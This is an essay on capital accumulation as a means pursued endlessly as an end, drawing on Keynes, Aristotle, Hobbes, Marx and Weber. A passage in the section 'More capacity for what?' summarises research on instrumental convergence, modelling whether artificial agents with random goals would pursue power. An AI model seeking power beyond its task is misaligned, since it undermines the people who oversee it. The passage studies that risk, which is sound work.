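# Capital accumulation as a case of means pursued endlessly as ends

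## Means, ends and wealth sought without limit

Capital accumulation is the process in which owners of wealth invest it and reinvest the gains instead of spending them. Most accounts treat it as a means to some other end, as when a household saves for old age or a country builds factories so that its people can consume more later. These accounts do not easily explain people who keep earning long after they have more than they will ever spend, or firms that reinvest for generations. Philosophers since antiquity have argued about whether such conduct makes sense. Social theorists from Marx onwards have asked whether a whole economy could run on it, and some writers on artificial intelligence now use it as a model of a machine that optimizes without stopping.

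The economist John Maynard Keynes, in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), illustrated the puzzle with a story from Lewis Carroll's novel *Sylvie and Bruno*. A tailor visits a professor to collect a debt that has doubled every year and is now £2,000. The professor offers him £4,000 if he will wait another year, and the tailor agrees. The professor then tells a child that he will never have to pay, because the tailor will always think it worth waiting another year to get twice as much. Each decision to wait looks sensible, but together they leave the tailor with nothing. Keynes expected that people would one day consider it a kind of illness to love money as a possession rather than as a means to "the enjoyments and realities of life". He thought they would be free to do so only once accumulating wealth had lost its social importance.

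A final end is something that someone wants for its own sake, such as an evening with a friend. A general means is something useful for almost any end, such as money, power or productive capacity. For example, £40 could serve thousands of purposes, but the concert ticket it buys serves only one. Capital is wealth that its owner uses to get back more wealth, so an oven is capital in a bakery but not in a family kitchen. Accumulation means turning the gains from capital back into capital, as when a baker spends the year's profit on a second oven instead of a holiday. A pure accumulator reinvests everything and never spends on any other end, as Carroll's tailor does, at least with this debt.

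### Aristotle on ends and on money-making

Aristotle begins his search for the best human life in the *Nicomachean Ethics* with chains of purposes. Bridle-making serves riding, and riding serves the general's art. He argues that if we chose everything for the sake of something else, the process would go on to infinity and our desire would be "empty and vain", so there must be something we want for itself. Wealth cannot be that thing, because it is "merely useful and for the sake of something else", and a later chapter lists it alongside flutes and instruments in general.

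Elizabeth Anscombe, Peter Geach and other philosophers have accused Aristotle of moving fallaciously from "every chain of purposes ends somewhere" to "all chains end in the same place". Vranas (2005), in *Aristotle on the Best Good*, argues that Aristotle did not commit this fallacy but made a subtler mistake. A finite chain may never reach a final end because it can run in a circle, as when someone pursues *a* because of *b*, *b* because of *c*, and *c* because of *a*. A manufacturer who wants money to buy looms, looms to make cloth, and cloth to get money is in such a circle. Sarah Broadie and Christopher Rowe, whom Vranas quotes, reply that a person in this position could gain everything she desires and still gain nothing she really wants, since she wants none of it for its own sake. Vranas answers that she may also want one of the items for itself, as the manufacturer would if he simply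 liked having money. The circle would then contain a final end, though Aristotle would hardly have respected it.

Even without the gap, the argument is about what makes a pursuit worthwhile. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives a modern version. If we ask why it is good to help people in need, then what is good about that answer, and so on, we must eventually reach something whose goodness does not derive from anything further. This claim is about where goodness comes from, so a person can still follow a chain of purposes that justifies nothing, as the tailor does.

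Aristotle's *Politics* explains why people accumulate wealth without limit by separating two arts of getting it. The head of a household needs food, tools and other useful things, and wealth of this sort is a stock of instruments. No art needs instruments unlimited in number or size, because its end limits its means. A doctor, for example, aims at as much health as possible, but not at as many scalpels as possible. In trade, the same money becomes the end instead of a means. Since every art pursues its end without limit, the reasoning that limits the household's stores sets no limit on the trader's wealth.

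He also explains how this came about. A shoe can be worn or exchanged. Barter is limited because people stop exchanging when they have enough. People adopted coin to make trade over distances easier, and traders then learned by experience which exchanges brought the most profit. Thakkar (2023), in *Aristotle on Moneymaking*, points out that on this account money is two steps removed from anything good, because a sum of money is a capacity to acquire useful things, and useful things have value only when someone uses them to live well. Midas, who turned his food into gold and starved, had money but neither useful things nor a good life.

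Aristotle explains the mistake first by saying that both arts use the same instrument, so householders come to think their job is to increase their money, or at least never to lose any. He also says that people who are intent on living, but not on living well, have unlimited desires and so want unlimited means. These explanations describe two different people. The first has come to treat the growing hoard as his goal, while the second wants pleasure, has no idea how much would be enough, and collects money to buy it. Their financial accounts may look identical, but only the hoarder has turned a means into an end, a change of mind that John Stuart Mill and Georg Simmel later described in detail. Marx quoted these pages of Aristotle in *Capital Volume One* when he argued that the circulation of money as capital has no limits.

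Scholars disagree about how much is enough. DesRoches (2014), in *On Aristotle's Natural Limit*, holds that only Aristotle's ethics can supply the answer, because "getting enough" must mean enough for some purpose, and that purpose is a good human life. The historian of economic thought S. Todd Lowry read the limit more loosely, as one that applies while people seek money only to buy goods for use. Someone who starts seeking money for another purpose therefore escapes the limit on Lowry's reading but violates it on DesRoches's. In a later book of the *Politics*, Aristotle supports a limit by arguing that too much of any useful thing must either harm its owner or be of no use. This is persuasive for hammers but less so for money, because spare money can always buy something of a different kind. The argument works only with the further premise that a good life requires a limited amount of everything.

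Aristotle also tells the story of the philosopher Thales, who was mocked for his poverty. Thales hired all the olive presses of Miletus and Chios cheaply in winter and rented them out at a high price at harvest time, to show that philosophers can easily be rich if they like. The deal itself was pure profit-seeking, but DesRoches suggests that Aristotle could count buying and selling for gain as household provision so long as the needs of the household govern it in the long run. If so, a single profitable deal doesn't show whether someone pursues wealth as an end. We would have to see what they do with the gain.

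### Hobbes on power after power

In *Of the Difference of Manners*, chapter 11 of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes denies that there is any utmost aim or greatest good of the kind the old moral philosophers wrote about. He argues that happiness is a continual progress of desire from one object to the next, and that a person whose desires have come to an end can no more live than one whose senses have stopped. He attributes to all mankind "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power" that ends only in death.

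Hobbes argues that people seek more power because they cannot secure the means to live well that they already have without acquiring more. They do not always hope for greater delights, and many could be content with moderate power. This is why kings, who have the most power, try to secure it by laws at home and wars abroad. When they have done so, they find new desires, for fame, ease or admiration.

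So Hobbes disagrees with Aristotle about less than he seems to. He denies that one final end brings desire to rest, but everyone he describes wants power for some purpose: kings want ease and fame, and ordinary people want to keep what they have. He does undermine the limit on instruments. A household needs a finite stock of tools if its needs depend on the household alone, but if two neighbouring lords each need slightly more soldiers than the other, no number is enough for both. Keynes made the same point about the needs that people feel only because satisfying them lifts them above their fellows. These needs may be insatiable, since they rise with the general level. Endless accumulation can therefore come from people with ordinary ends who fear or envy their rivals.

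### More capacity for what?

The harder case is an agent with no further end at all, which seeks only more capacity, not comfort, safety or glory. The regress objection is that this description makes no sense, because capacity is always capacity to do something. Deciding which of two positions offers more capacity requires comparing what each makes possible. Unless one set of possibilities includes the other, that comparison depends on which possibilities matter, and an agent without further ends has no view about that. The agent would then have no measure of "more capacity" and could never tell whether it was succeeding.

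Comparing capacity is easy when one holding includes everything another offers. At the same prices, £110 buys everything that £100 buys and leaves £10 over, so it gives more capacity whatever the owner wants. A wheat field and a fishing boat are harder to compare because neither provides everything the other does. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, formalises a similar difficulty while studying instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals will seek many of the same means. Tarsney represents an agent's situation as a finite tree of choices and chance events, in which each position leaves open a set of probability distributions over final outcomes. To model ignorance of the agent's goals, Tarsney draws its utility function over those outcomes at random, with no bias towards any outcome. A means is convergent, roughly, if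 an agent with goals drawn in this way would more likely than not pursue it.

Power passes this test on several definitions, to differing degrees. But Tarsney also proves that no convergent means gives a complete ranking of the options an agent might face. In many situations, nobody can tell which option gives the agent more power without some information about its final goals. The ranking is more informative when the agent has a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, as one would expect, since an agent that could bring about anything could bring about whatever any other agent could. The regress objection is therefore too strong as a general claim, but it is right about a large class of choices.

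The usefulness of a means does not show that anyone will pursue it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) distinguishes the claim that a means would help agents achieve many goals from the claim that agents will actually pursue it. The second claim is much harder to establish, because agents have several goals and are not always willing to sacrifice the others to one. Hobbes argued that people also pursue more means because they cannot secure the ones they already have without acquiring more.

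A defender of the pure accumulator can reply that the accumulator pursues a quantity rather than a capacity. A money balance is a number, so any two balances can be compared, regardless of who holds them or what the holders want. The balance is then the agent's final end, and the agent can increase it without any idea of what the money is for. The pursuit may be pointless, but it is possible, and an observer can measure its progress.

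This reply works, but it has a drawback, because the number can stop measuring the capacity it once measured. The tailor's claim, for example, doubles every year but will never buy him a loaf. Aristotle reports that some of his contemporaries called coin a sham because it becomes worthless as soon as its users replace it with something else. A balance measures general means only while other people accept the money, and they accept it because they want to buy things with it.

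### Whose end, and what it depends on

So far the agent has mostly been a person, but writers on this subject also attribute ends to organizations and to whole processes, and each requires different evidence. A person has an end if she wants something, and we can ask her about it or watch what she gives up for it. A company may have a rule that it reinvests all its profits, which the directors enforce even though none of the staff cares about it. The evidence for the company's end is its rules and what happens when they conflict with the wishes of the people inside it.

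A process can also move steadily in one direction without anyone intending it. Keynes calculated that the £40,000 or so that Elizabeth I invested from Francis Drake's plunder, growing at 3¼ per cent a year from 1580, would come to roughly the £4 billion that Britain held abroad in 1930. This growth did not require anyone to stop spending, since Keynes reckoned that the British brought home and enjoyed half of the yearly return. Nobody in 1580 was aiming at £4 billion, so calling such growth the "end" of British capital is at best a figure of speech.

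The stability of a pursuit of means is easy to confuse with its selectability. A pursuit is stable if it persists without turning into spending, breaking down or being stopped. It is selectable if its followers gain wealth or numbers relative to rivals with other ends. A miser who keeps coins under the floor for fifty years has a stable habit, but it is not selectable, because his neighbours who invest grow richer than he does. A founder who reinvests every penny may drive her competitors out of business, which would make her pursuit selectable, but it is not stable if her children inherit the firm, sell it and spend the money.

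Critics of endless accumulation often call it parasitic on ordinary wants. This can mean any of three kinds of dependence. One is *conceptual dependence*, in which the means count as means only because someone has ends that they serve. A banknote, for example, is just a piece of paper on an island where nobody will give anything for it. The regress objection, so far as it succeeds, supports only conceptual dependence.

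*Causal dependence* holds if accumulation would stop once nobody bought, worked or lent for ends of their own. For example, a landlord who puts every month's rent towards another flat still needs tenants who want somewhere to live. Whether all accumulation depends on other people's ends in this way is an empirical question about who buys the output and who does the work, so it can't be settled by analysing the word "means".

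*Motivational dependence* holds if the people who carry out the accumulation do it for their own ends, such as wages, status or security. The manager of a fund that reinvests all its income may run it faithfully for thirty years because her salary pays for her children's schooling. The landlord, by contrast, might care only about how many flats he owns. His accumulation would then serve no further end of his, but it would still stop if the tenants left.

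## Marx on money that exists to become more money

In chapter 4 of *Capital Volume One* (1867), Marx distinguishes two ways of using money by the order in which people buy and sell. A peasant sells corn for £3 and buys clothes with the money. Marx writes this as C-M-C, since a commodity turns into money and then into another commodity. A merchant instead buys 2,000 pounds of cotton for £100 and sells it for £110, so his money turns into a commodity and then back into money, or M-C-M.

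The peasant's purpose lies outside trade. He wants clothes, and once he has bought them the £3 is gone and the exchange is complete. He may sell more corn next year, but that will be a separate sale, and his need for clothes and other goods limits how often he has to sell. The merchant advances his £100 rather than spending it, letting it go only to get it back.

C-M-C makes sense even if the corn and the clothes are worth the same, because they are different things and the peasant would rather have the clothes. The merchant begins and ends with money, and one sum of money differs from another only in size. If he gets back only £100, he has taken a risk for nothing, and keeping the £100 at home like a miser would have been simpler and safer. Marx therefore writes the full formula as M-C-M′, where M′ = M + ΔM. Here M is £100, the increment ΔM is £10 and M′ is £110. He calls the increment surplus-value,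 and he calls money that goes through this movement capital. The merchant aims to end with more money, but he may misjudge the market and sell for £50.

The merchant now has £110, a single sum as suitable for buying cotton as the original £100 was. If he spends it on himself, it stops being capital, and if he locks it away, it earns nothing. So any reason he had for increasing £100 applies equally to £110, and then to £121. Michael Heinrich, in *An Introduction to the Three Volumes of Karl Marx's Capital*, adds that the circuit provides no basis for judging a gain of 10 per cent too little and 20 per cent enough, or for stopping after one round or after ten. Marx concludes, following Aristotle, that the circulation of money as capital is an end in itself and has no limits.

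Marx's argument doesn't fully support this conclusion. He has shown that the circuit contains no stopping point, but the merchant may have his own reason to stop. Suppose he starts with £100 and wants a farm that costs £1,000. If he makes 10 per cent on each deal and reinvests all his money, he can buy the farm and retire after 25 deals. Every deal had the form M-C-M′, but together they served a final end. Marx's wording allows for this, because he says that the inducement to enlarge £110 is the same as for £100 "if, then, the expansion of value is once aimed at". The argument still needs a reason why people aim at expanding value and go on doing so.

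A capitalist can make money endlessly without accumulating it. In *Capital Volume II*, Marx describes a spinner who advances £422, of which £50 goes on wages and the rest on cotton, machinery and other means of production. His yarn sells for £500, which leaves £78 of surplus-value. If he spends the £78 on his household and advances £422 again, he can complete M-C-M′ every year without his capital growing. Marx calls this simple reproduction. He adds that the capitalist's consumption can rise even though the purpose of the process is enrichment. A pure accumulator has to reinvest all of the surplus-value (ΔM), which the formula does not require.

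### The miser and the capitalist

Marx treats the capitalist as a role, which an owner of money fills only so far as his sole motive is to acquire more and more wealth in the abstract. In that role he is "capital personified", and he aims at endless profit-making rather than at the goods he handles or the profit on any one deal. Marx quotes the eighteenth-century economist Antonio Genovesi, who observed that a merchant counts the money he has already made as almost nothing and always looks to the future.

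The miser and the capitalist share a passion for wealth, but the miser has a worse method. He tries to increase his money by keeping it out of trade, while the capitalist increases his by repeatedly putting it back in. Marx describes the miser as a capitalist gone mad and the capitalist as a rational miser. By "rational" he means only that the capitalist's method suits his aim, not that the aim is sensible.

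The capitalist is a role, and Heinrich points out that a salaried manager with a few shares can fill it as well as a mill owner who founds a dynasty. An owner who takes money out of the business for another purpose is, to that extent, no longer acting as a capitalist. The example of a mill owner who collects paintings therefore does little to refute Marx's description. For the same reason, the description doesn't show what rich people want, and it leaves open why people take up the role and what keeps them in it.

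### What keeps the circuit going

Some interpreters of Marx trace the endless pursuit of money to the nature of money itself. In Heinrich's reconstruction, money is supposed to be value in an independent and lasting form, but in ordinary trade it can't be both, because hoarded money becomes a useless object and spent money is gone. Money stays in use without being lost to its owner only if it buys goods that are then sold. Since getting back the same sum brings no advantage, the owner must get back more.

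Endnotes' *The Systematic Dialectic Of Capital As A Dialectic Of Class Struggle* makes a related argument that because selling and buying are separate events, a farmer who needs clothes may find nobody to buy his corn, and people can protect themselves against this by building up money in advance. This gives them a reason to save enough to survive a bad season, but not to accumulate without limit. In *One Hundred Years of Marxist Social Science*, an essay in the London Review of Books, the social theorist Jon Elster rejects the whole attempt to derive capital from money as a "conceptual sleight of hand". He is right that we cannot infer what money's owners will do from an analysis of what money is, since they could use coins for centuries and keep only modest reserves.

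Marx gives a better answer in chapter 24, on how surplus-value turns into capital. He says the passion for wealth is a personal quirk in the miser, but in the capitalist it is the effect of a social mechanism in which he is only one of the wheels. The mechanism is competition, which each capitalist experiences as "external coercive laws". He has to keep extending his capital to preserve it, and he can extend it only by accumulating.

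Suppose two mills sell yarn at 12 pence a pound, and each pound costs 10 pence to make. One owner spends her profits on better machines, which cut her cost to 8 pence, and she lowers her price to 9. The other owner, who spent his profits on a country house, must match her price and loses a penny on every pound of yarn he sells. Heinrich argues that this pressure, not greed, explains why capitalists constantly try to raise their profits. They need the money mainly to modernise their plant and to bring out new products when the old ones no longer sell. The competition continues even after the slower owner buys the same machines. Christopher Arthur (2022), in *The Spectre of Capital*, notes that the first firm to adopt a new technique earns an extra profit, which disappears once its rivals catch up. Each firm then has a reason to look for the next improvement.

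Like the people Hobbes described, the mill owner has to acquire more to keep what she has. But Heinrich's capitalist has to reinvest only if she wants to remain a capitalist, and she can instead sell her business and live on the proceeds. Even if she stays, keeping pace with her rivals may take much less than her whole profit. If every mill in the county reinvests half of what it earns, half may be enough. An owner with a protected monopoly can reinvest even less. So the argument explains why firms in competitive trades reinvest at some minimum rate, but it does not explain a pure accumulator.

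### Accumulating and enjoying

The owner of surplus-value decides how much of it to consume and how much to turn back into capital. In Marx's example, an owner with £3,000 of surplus-value capitalises 80 per cent of it, adding £2,400 to his capital. For Marx, so far as the owner acts merely as personified capital, his own consumption is a robbery against accumulation, much as double-entry bookkeeping charges an owner's private spending against his capital.

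But the capitalist also likes comfort, and Marx uses Dr Aikin's 1795 history of Manchester to show how this side of him grows. The early manufacturers worked hard and lived plainly. In the first part of the eighteenth century, a manufacturer who served his guests a pint of foreign wine could expect his neighbours to shake their heads. An evening at the public house cost sixpence for a glass of punch and a penny for tobacco. Nobody in business kept a carriage until 1758. By the last thirty years of the century, spending and luxury had grown greatly, paid for by trade with every part of Europe.

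Marx adds that luxury eventually becomes a business necessity. A display of wealth persuades lenders that the owner can repay them, so some of his spending is a cost of raising capital. He spends the rest for enjoyment. Marx borrows two lines from Goethe's *Faust* about two souls in one breast to describe the conflict between the passion for accumulating and the desire for enjoyment.

On this account, the nearly pure accumulator is a stage that owners pass through. Marx places him at the dawn of capitalist production and says that every capitalist upstart repeats the stage. Marx also observes that spending can rise with accumulation without either necessarily restricting the other, so capital may keep growing even though the single-minded pursuit of it is unstable in any one owner. If the spinner's capital grew tenfold to £4,220 and earned at the same rate, he would have £780 a year. He could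 spend £300 and still reinvest £480, six times his entire profit when he was young and frugal. Aikin's history is consistent with this account but cannot confirm it, because it covers only one town and records manufacturers' drink and carriages, not the share of profits they saved.

In the chapter's most quoted line, "Accumulate, accumulate! That is Moses and the prophets!", Marx is mocking the creed of the classical economists, though the line is easy to read as his own description of how capitalists live. In his view, these economists treated the capitalist as a machine for turning surplus-value into more capital. Marx himself thought accumulation had a historical use, because capitalists, by forcing people to produce for production's sake, develop the productive powers that a freer society would need as its material basis. If he was right, the accumulation that capitalists pursue as an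 end will prove to be a means to a freer society, which they never intended.

Marx also reports that Thomas Malthus, around 1820, proposed settling the conflict by dividing the work. Capitalists engaged in production would accumulate, while landlords, office-holders and well-paid clergymen would spend. The scheme assumes that people who accumulate need other people who do not. A follower of David Ricardo objected that it would hold back production, and that it was unfair to keep some people idle to spur on others.

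### Buyers and workers

Marx's own theory contains a similar dependence. The money in M-C-M′ has to pass through C, a commodity that somebody must want to buy. If the spinner cannot sell his yarn, he cannot replace his cotton or pay his workers, and *Capital Volume II* adds that his household spending suffers too. Heinrich writes that capitalist production satisfies needs only as a by-product of making profit. That may be true from the owner's point of view, but he would make no profit without satisfying those needs.

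A weaver may buy the spinner's yarn to make money in turn, or a merchant may store it, so the spinner's circuit can continue before anyone buys cloth to wear. Marx's successors used the schemes of reproduction in the second volume of *Capital* to argue at length about how far such chains could extend without a final consumer. Marx thought that economists had dodged the problem. In a footnote to chapter 4 of the first volume, he mocks J. R. MacCulloch for saying that an inextinguishable passion for gain drives capitalists, and then crediting the same capitalists with an insatiable hunger for boots, hats, eggs and calico when he had to explain away overproduction.

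Heinrich writes that when production outruns what people and firms can pay for, goods pile up, firms go bankrupt and workers lose their jobs. He does not conclude from these crises that accumulation must eventually end. Bankruptcies remove the least profitable competitors, and cheap equipment and low wages restore the profits of the survivors, who start to invest again. Marx suggested in one passage of an early manuscript that production for exchange would collapse, but Heinrich argues that Marx implicitly abandoned the idea in *Capital*.

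Accumulation also depends on workers, according to Marx's explanation of where ΔM comes from. If the cotton merchant gained his £10 by overcharging his customer, the customer lost £10, and the two together are no richer. To explain how capital as a whole can grow, Marx assumes that everything sells at its full value. The owner must then find a commodity whose use creates more value than the commodity costs. That commodity is labour-power, the ability to work, which workers sell for a set time. Its value is the value of the goods that a worker's household needs for a normal life in its society.

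Heinrich illustrates this with an eight-hour day. In three hours the worker produces value equal to her wage, and in the other five she produces surplus-value. If each hour adds £1 of value, she adds £8 in a day, receives £3, and leaves the owner with £5. Marx calls this exploitation, but Heinrich stresses that the term does not mean wages are low or that anyone cheated her, since she received the full value of what she sold.

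The worker sells her labour-power because she has no good alternative. Heinrich explains that workers in Marx's theory are legally free to sell their labour-power, but also "free" of any land or machinery with which they could support themselves. If they earned well above their living costs for long enough, they could acquire property and would no longer be under the same compulsion. Marx remarks that if labourers could live on air "they could not be bought at any price". Employers try to push the cost of labour towards zero, but they rely on people who have to eat. Accumulation therefore has a strong causal dependence on workers' needs, because it would stop if workers had no needs that their wages could meet.

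Many economists reject the labour theory of value on which this explanation rests. Elster regards it as decisively refuted. He argues that different kinds of labour often cannot be reduced to a common unit, so the amount of labour in a commodity has no definite meaning. Even when they can, he argues, economists can calculate prices and the rate of profit directly from the technical conditions of production, so working out labour values first is pointless. Arthur accepts such calculations, which go back to the economist Piero Sraffa, but says that they take physical output as given. They therefore do not explain how owners get workers to produce a surplus, which depends on conflict in the workplace.

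The disagreement matters most in an example that critics of the labour theory use, in which machines do all the work. The critics calculate that owners would still make positive profits without any labour to exploit. Arthur grants that there might be such a "profit", but he calls it rent. He denies that an economy run by robots would be capitalist, because he stipulates that capital exploits wage labour. This definition does not rule out the owners turning money into more money, so long as somebody bought the output. Without the labour theory, then, accumulation depends on workers because of the technology we have, and better technology could weaken that dependence.

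Most of what Marx says about the aims of accumulation does not depend on the labour theory of value. The difference between C-M-C and M-C-M′ requires only money prices. The pressure to reinvest requires only that investment can lower costs or improve products, and the spinner has to find a buyer with or without the theory. Elster would also keep Marx's analysis of how sensible individual decisions combine into results that nobody intended. For example, each employer wants to pay his own workers little, because that raises his profit, but wants other employers to pay theirs well, because those workers are his customers. If all employers cut wages, their sales may fall.

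### Does capital have aims of its own?

Marx often writes as if capital, rather than people, were acting. In chapter 4, he describes value as the active factor in a process of its own, in which it passes through money and commodities, throws off surplus-value, and "lays golden eggs". In the older English translation, value takes on an "automatically active character", and in the newer one, which Heinrich quotes, it is an "automatic subject". Marx's readers disagree about how literally to take this.

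In *Time, Labor, and Social Domination* (1993), the social theorist Moishe Postone took the idea of capital as an automatic subject more literally than most. Marx200's memorial essay *For Moishe Postone* likens this subject to the philosopher G. W. F. Hegel's Geist, a spirit that develops through its own activity. Postone held that capitalism dominates people abstractly, which Heinrich (2015), in *Too much production*, explains as a structural compulsion that has no centre and binds every member of society. Postone looked forward to the abolition of this subject, after which people could direct their own social practices for the first time. Blunden (2005) quotes Postone on this and asks who would abolish it, if capital is the subject and Postone gives social classes so small a role.

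Arthur goes further and calls capital the subject of modernity. He says that it pursues its aims at the expense of ours, with workers and capitalists as its agents. He argues this partly by comparing capital's structure to Hegel's logic, where a concept produces its own stages and maintains itself through them. Capital likewise turns into wages, machines and goods, then back into a larger sum of money. Arthur also claims that nobody can say what is going on in a factory without mentioning the increase of money.

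He supports this with a thought experiment. Suppose a punitive inheritance tax drove out every rich owner, and pension funds, insurance companies and unit trusts came to hold all the shares on behalf of ordinary people. Managers would still run the factories for profit, so capitalism does not need a class of capitalists. This is a good reason to separate a firm's aims from the tastes of the rich, but the firm still has human purposes, because the savers want pensions and the managers want their salaries. Endnotes, which largely follows Arthur's reconstruction, says that capital's movement works through its relation to the workers and through the material interests of the people who act for it and benefit from it, which is a form of motivational dependence. Arthur describes his book as philosophy, not economics, so he does not offer it as evidence about how actual economies behave.

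Heinrich agrees that the capitalist carries out a logic he did not choose, and says that capital, not the capitalist, is the subject of the process. But he regards "automatic subject" as a deliberate paradox, since an automaton is lifeless and a subject decides what happens. Value only seems to increase by itself, as when a bank invites customers to let their money work for them. This appearance hides a relation between people who own the means of production and people who have to work for them. Marx calls it *fetishism* when people mistake a feature of such relations for a natural power of things. Heinrich emphasises that nobody has to deceive them, because the appearance arises from dealing with one another through commodities and money, and capitalists believe it as readily as workers do. Werner Bonefeld, in *Critical Theory and the Critique of Political Economy*, similarly holds that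 social relations appear in the form of economic things that move by themselves.

Michael Lebowitz gives another reason why capital seems to be the only subject, if there is one at all. He thinks a "critical silence" in *Capital* creates this impression. Jackson quotes this explanation when comparing Lebowitz with Postone.

Arthur and Heinrich agree on much of what an observer could check. Both think that owners are under pressure to accumulate and that the role of capitalist can pass from owners to managers or funds. They disagree about whether anything beyond the people, contracts and rivalries aims at growth. Unlike a company, a whole economy has no directors and no rule that it must grow. Heinrich's reading is therefore simpler, since adding something else with that aim explains nothing more if rivalry among owners and the needs of workers already explain the growth.

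### Explaining events by what capital needs

The language of aims does more harm when writers use it to explain particular events, for instance by saying that a school system exists because capital needs docile workers. Elster calls this functional explanation, because it explains something by its useful consequences. He accepts it only when the writer can describe a mechanism by which the consequences help keep the thing in existence. In biology, that mechanism is natural selection. Sharp teeth help an animal survive and leave offspring that also have sharp teeth. Showing only that schools are useful to employers does not explain why schools exist.

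If parliament passes a law limiting the working day, a writer can say that capital needed a healthy workforce, and if parliament rejects it, the same writer can say that capital needed long hours. Elster (1979), in *Ulysses and the Sirens*, describes this as "heads I win, tails you lose", since any policy that hurts capitalists today can count as serving them in the long run. *Interrogations #9. Functional Explanation*, a set of course notes on Elster, lists the interests such a writer can appeal to: those of the individual capitalist, of the capitalist class, or of "Capital" itself. Almost any act of the state will serve one of these.

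Elster also objects to explanations that appeal to the long run. Someone with intentions can accept a loss now for a gain later, but a feedback process cannot. If a policy survived only because of its effects on capitalists, its early harm would cause it to disappear or change before the benefits arrived. Anyone who says that capital makes short-term sacrifices therefore has to assume a planner, and Elster finds no evidence of one.

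Levine, Sober and Wright agree in *Marxism and Methodological Individualism* that it is worth finding out how individual actions produce large-scale patterns, but they deny that every social explanation reduces to facts about individuals. In the mill example, one owner may reinvest out of fear, another out of ambition and a third because her bank insists. To explain why so few mills in the district spend all their profits, it may be more informative to know that the ones that did went bankrupt.

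This is also the kind of mechanism Elster asks for. If owners who spend too much really do fail, the surviving firms will be those that reinvest, whatever their owners want and without any plan by capital. This explains much less than talk of capital's needs seems to. It applies to firms that can go bankrupt, not to parliaments or schools, and it selects for whatever keeps a firm in business now. It also cannot explain how reinvestment began, because competition can favour frugal owners only once some exist. Elster thinks Marx tried to settle this by analysing the concept of money, whereas Max Weber studied historical evidence to find out how early capitalists acquired the motive to reinvest.

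## Weber on acquisition as a duty, and the tests of Weber's account

In *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* (1905), the German sociologist Max Weber traced the motive for reinvesting to an attitude toward money that he called the spirit of capitalism. He found it in almost pure form in Benjamin Franklin's advice to young tradesmen in eighteenth-century Pennsylvania.

Franklin says that time is money and works out the cost of wasted time. Someone who can earn ten shillings a day but idles for half of it has thrown away five shillings, on top of whatever he spent on amusement. A groat (four pence) spent idly every day comes to more than £6 a year, which was the yearly interest on a £100 loan. Franklin adds that money can produce more money. Five shillings turned over in trade become six, then seven shillings and threepence, and eventually £100, after 33 rounds at that rate.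 He compares wasting a crown, a five-shilling coin, to killing a breeding sow and so destroying all her descendants, because whoever "murders a crown" destroys the scores of pounds it might have produced.

Any shrewd merchant could agree with Franklin's arithmetic. Weber was interested in Franklin's view that waste is a failure of duty rather than foolishness. Weber contrasts him with the Augsburg banker Jacob Fugger, who refused to retire because he wanted to make money as long as he could. Fugger was following a personal inclination and did not suggest that anyone was obliged to share it, whereas Franklin's maxims treat increasing one's capital as a duty.

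According to Weber, the highest good of this ethic is to earn more and more money while strictly avoiding any spontaneous enjoyment of life. The ethic treats acquisition so purely as an end in itself that acquiring looks "absolutely irrational" from the standpoint of the individual's happiness. The economist Lujo Brentano objected that, on this account, people had rationally disciplined their lives for the sake of an irrational way of living. In a note, Weber accepted this description but added that a thing is "never irrational in itself", only from a particular standpoint. A hedonist thinks every ascetic rule irrational, and an unbeliever thinks the same of every religious way of life.

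So critics who call a pure accumulator irrational have shown only that his conduct does not serve his happiness, or some other end they have in mind. He may be consistent even if he never stops accumulating. We still need to know what his own standpoint is, and the phrase "end in itself" is ambiguous. Weber also says that earning money is the result and expression of skill in a *calling*, the work that a person is morally bound to do, and that this skill is the real core of Franklin's ethic. On that reading, the work is the final end and the money shows how well someone has done it.

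### Greed, habit and the mowers

Weber did not think capitalists were greedier than other people. In an introduction written in 1920, he says that waiters, coachmen, gamblers and beggars have always wanted as much money as possible, that this impulse in itself has nothing to do with capitalism, and that capitalism may even consist in restraining it. He identifies capitalism with the pursuit of "forever renewed profit" through a continuous business run by calculation. The owners value their assets at the start of a period, estimate the profit from each decision, and check at the end whether the assets are worth more.

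Merchants in Babylon, India and China already calculated in this way, though crudely. Weber thought that the modern West added the rational organisation of free wage labour and the separation of the business from the household. This separation removes the limit that Aristotle placed on household wealth, because a separate firm's books don't record when its owners have enough.

Weber's best-known example concerns farm labourers. Employers paid mowers by the acre, and since bad weather could ruin a harvest, they raised the rate to get the work done faster. At 1 mark an acre, one man mowed 2½ acres a day and earned 2½ marks. At 1¼ marks an acre, he could easily have mowed 3 acres and earned 3¾ marks, but he mowed only 2 because that was enough to earn his usual 2½ marks. Weber concludes that people "by nature" want only to live as they are used to living and to earn enough for that, not to earn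 more and more. He calls this attitude traditionalism.

One such man is enough to refute the claim that everyone always wants as much money as possible. However, Weber does not count how many mowers behaved like this, and a worker could do so without being attached to tradition, because higher pay lets him afford more free time and some workers choose to take it. Whether the mower is following tradition or choosing free time, his other wants limit how much he earns.

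Employers also tried cutting the rate. At about 83 pfennigs an acre, the same man would have to mow 3 acres to earn his 2½ marks. Weber says this policy had limits, because poorly fed workers mow less and cheap labour fails wherever a job requires skill or care with expensive machinery. Such jobs need people who work as if work were an end in itself, and he thought only a long education could produce them. Marx's employers depend on workers having needs, but if those needs are fixed, as in Weber's example, workers may do less work when they are paid more.

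Business owners could be just as easily satisfied. Until about the middle of the nineteenth century, many Continental textile merchants, called putters-out, bought cloth that peasants had woven at home and sold it to middlemen. They invested capital, kept proper books and made a profit, so their business had the form M-C-M′. Yet they worked perhaps five or six hours a day, charged and paid customary prices, earned enough for a respectable life and spent much of the day at the tavern. Weber compiled this picture from several industries and places as an *ideal type*, a deliberately simplified model. It illustrates his claim that a business can be capitalist in form even if no one in it has the spirit of capitalism.

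### From doubt about salvation to reinvested profit

Weber's explanation of the new attitude starts from a religious worry. Calvinists believed in predestination, the doctrine that God had already decided who would be saved and that nobody could change this. Believers could not be certain they were among the chosen, so they looked for signs. Puritan ministers in England told them to seek assurance in hard, methodical work. Weber's main example is Richard Baxter, a seventeenth-century Presbyterian minister whose *Christian Directory* was a compendium of Puritan ethics.

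The medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas had taught that people must work to maintain themselves and their community, so someone who could live on his possessions was exempt. Baxter held that the rich had to work even though their needs were met, because God had commanded it, and that wasting time was the worst of sins. If God showed a believer a lawful way to earn more and the believer chose a less profitable one, he was refusing to be God's steward. Baxter told his readers they could work "to be rich for God, though not for the flesh and sin".

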